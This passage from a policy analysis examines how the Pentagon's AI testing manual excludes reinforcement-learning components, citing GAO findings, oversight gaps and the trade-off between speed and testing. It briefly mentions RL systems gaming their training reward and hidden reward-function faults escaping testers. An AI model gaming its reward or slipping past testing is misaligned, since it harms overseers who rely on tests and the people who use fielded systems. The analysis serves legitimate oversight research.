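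These answers alone are weak evidence. GAO warns that ten cases cannot show how common the problems are, and the department had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, a number its officials thought was probably too low. GAO's examples, such as automatic target recognition, also describe what a system does and not how developers trained it, so the survey provides only indirect evidence about RL. Still, if some teams do not know whether anyone will monitor an ordinary AI system, there is little reason to expect better monitoring of a component that the manual excludes.

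An Air Force respondent said that contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or the models' characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A tester who cannot see a classifier's training data will probably not be able to see an RL component's reward function either.

The Responsible AI Working Council, the Pentagon's main forum for solving such problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they met in that period. The manual came out in December 2024, so testers could not take questions about the excluded techniques to the council for most of the manual's first year. Of the 64 lines of work in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI, 29 were still unfinished in April 2026. The department has agreed to give the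 council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

### The case for speed

Officials who want fewer checks argue that delay also carries risks. In January 2026, Hegseth argued that the national security risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". His January strategy memo calls for an "AI first" force and sets new timelines for AI development. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), the memo that cut the test office, says that some of its functions were redundant or not required by law and slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. GAO agrees that the changes streamlined some processes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials said the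 cuts could speed up fielding, at the risk of losing independent oversight.

Delaying a system for more testing can lead to deaths the system would have prevented. Suppose an army loses two drivers a month on supply convoys, and a driverless vehicle would keep them off the road. Three more months of testing would mean six more deaths. If a hidden fault would kill 20 people before anyone corrected it, testing would save lives overall only if it had more than a 30% chance of finding and preventing such a fault. An official who thought the chance was 5% would be right to field the vehicle. But if the fault could affect a whole fleet and kill 200 people, any chance above 3% would justify the delay.

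Nobody can estimate these chances well without knowing how developers trained and tested the policy. Disclosing the reward function or identifying the simulator would take days, not months, so the need for speed is a weak reason not to require it. The department said in its 2022 plan that Responsible AI speeds up adoption, because people hesitate to use systems they do not trust.

According to GAO, the January strategy also directs the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect missions. For RL this could be an improvement, since mission results are harder to game than a training reward, although an average over missions can hide rare accidents. EconoTimes reports that the strategy also directs the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to align existing AI policy guidance with it. The testing manual could therefore be revised for reasons unrelated to the maturity of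 RL test methods, and the revision might loosen the rules instead of extending them to RL.

By contrast, Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the test office to carry out its duties, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office. The letter argues that the department is not meeting this requirement. In June 2026, the test office was still analysing its workload in response to questions from Congress.

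### Whether the exclusion has caused harm

No public evidence links the exclusion of RL to an accident or shows that any programme skipped a test because of it. The argument against the exclusion is based on what testers might miss.

The lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring, because the public could easily fail to hear of such a case. The department does not publish a list of fielded systems with RL-trained controllers, so nobody outside it can calculate an accident rate. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the operational test office has also removed its annual reports on weapons from its public website. If a vehicle did crash because of its reward function, investigators who had never seen the function might blame a sensor or the terrain.

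The 2026 defence bill described earlier would require the department to report incidents involving fully autonomous weapons. That would help, but it would not cover an unarmed supply vehicle. The reports would also need to include how developers trained the controller for readers to tell whether the exclusion matters.
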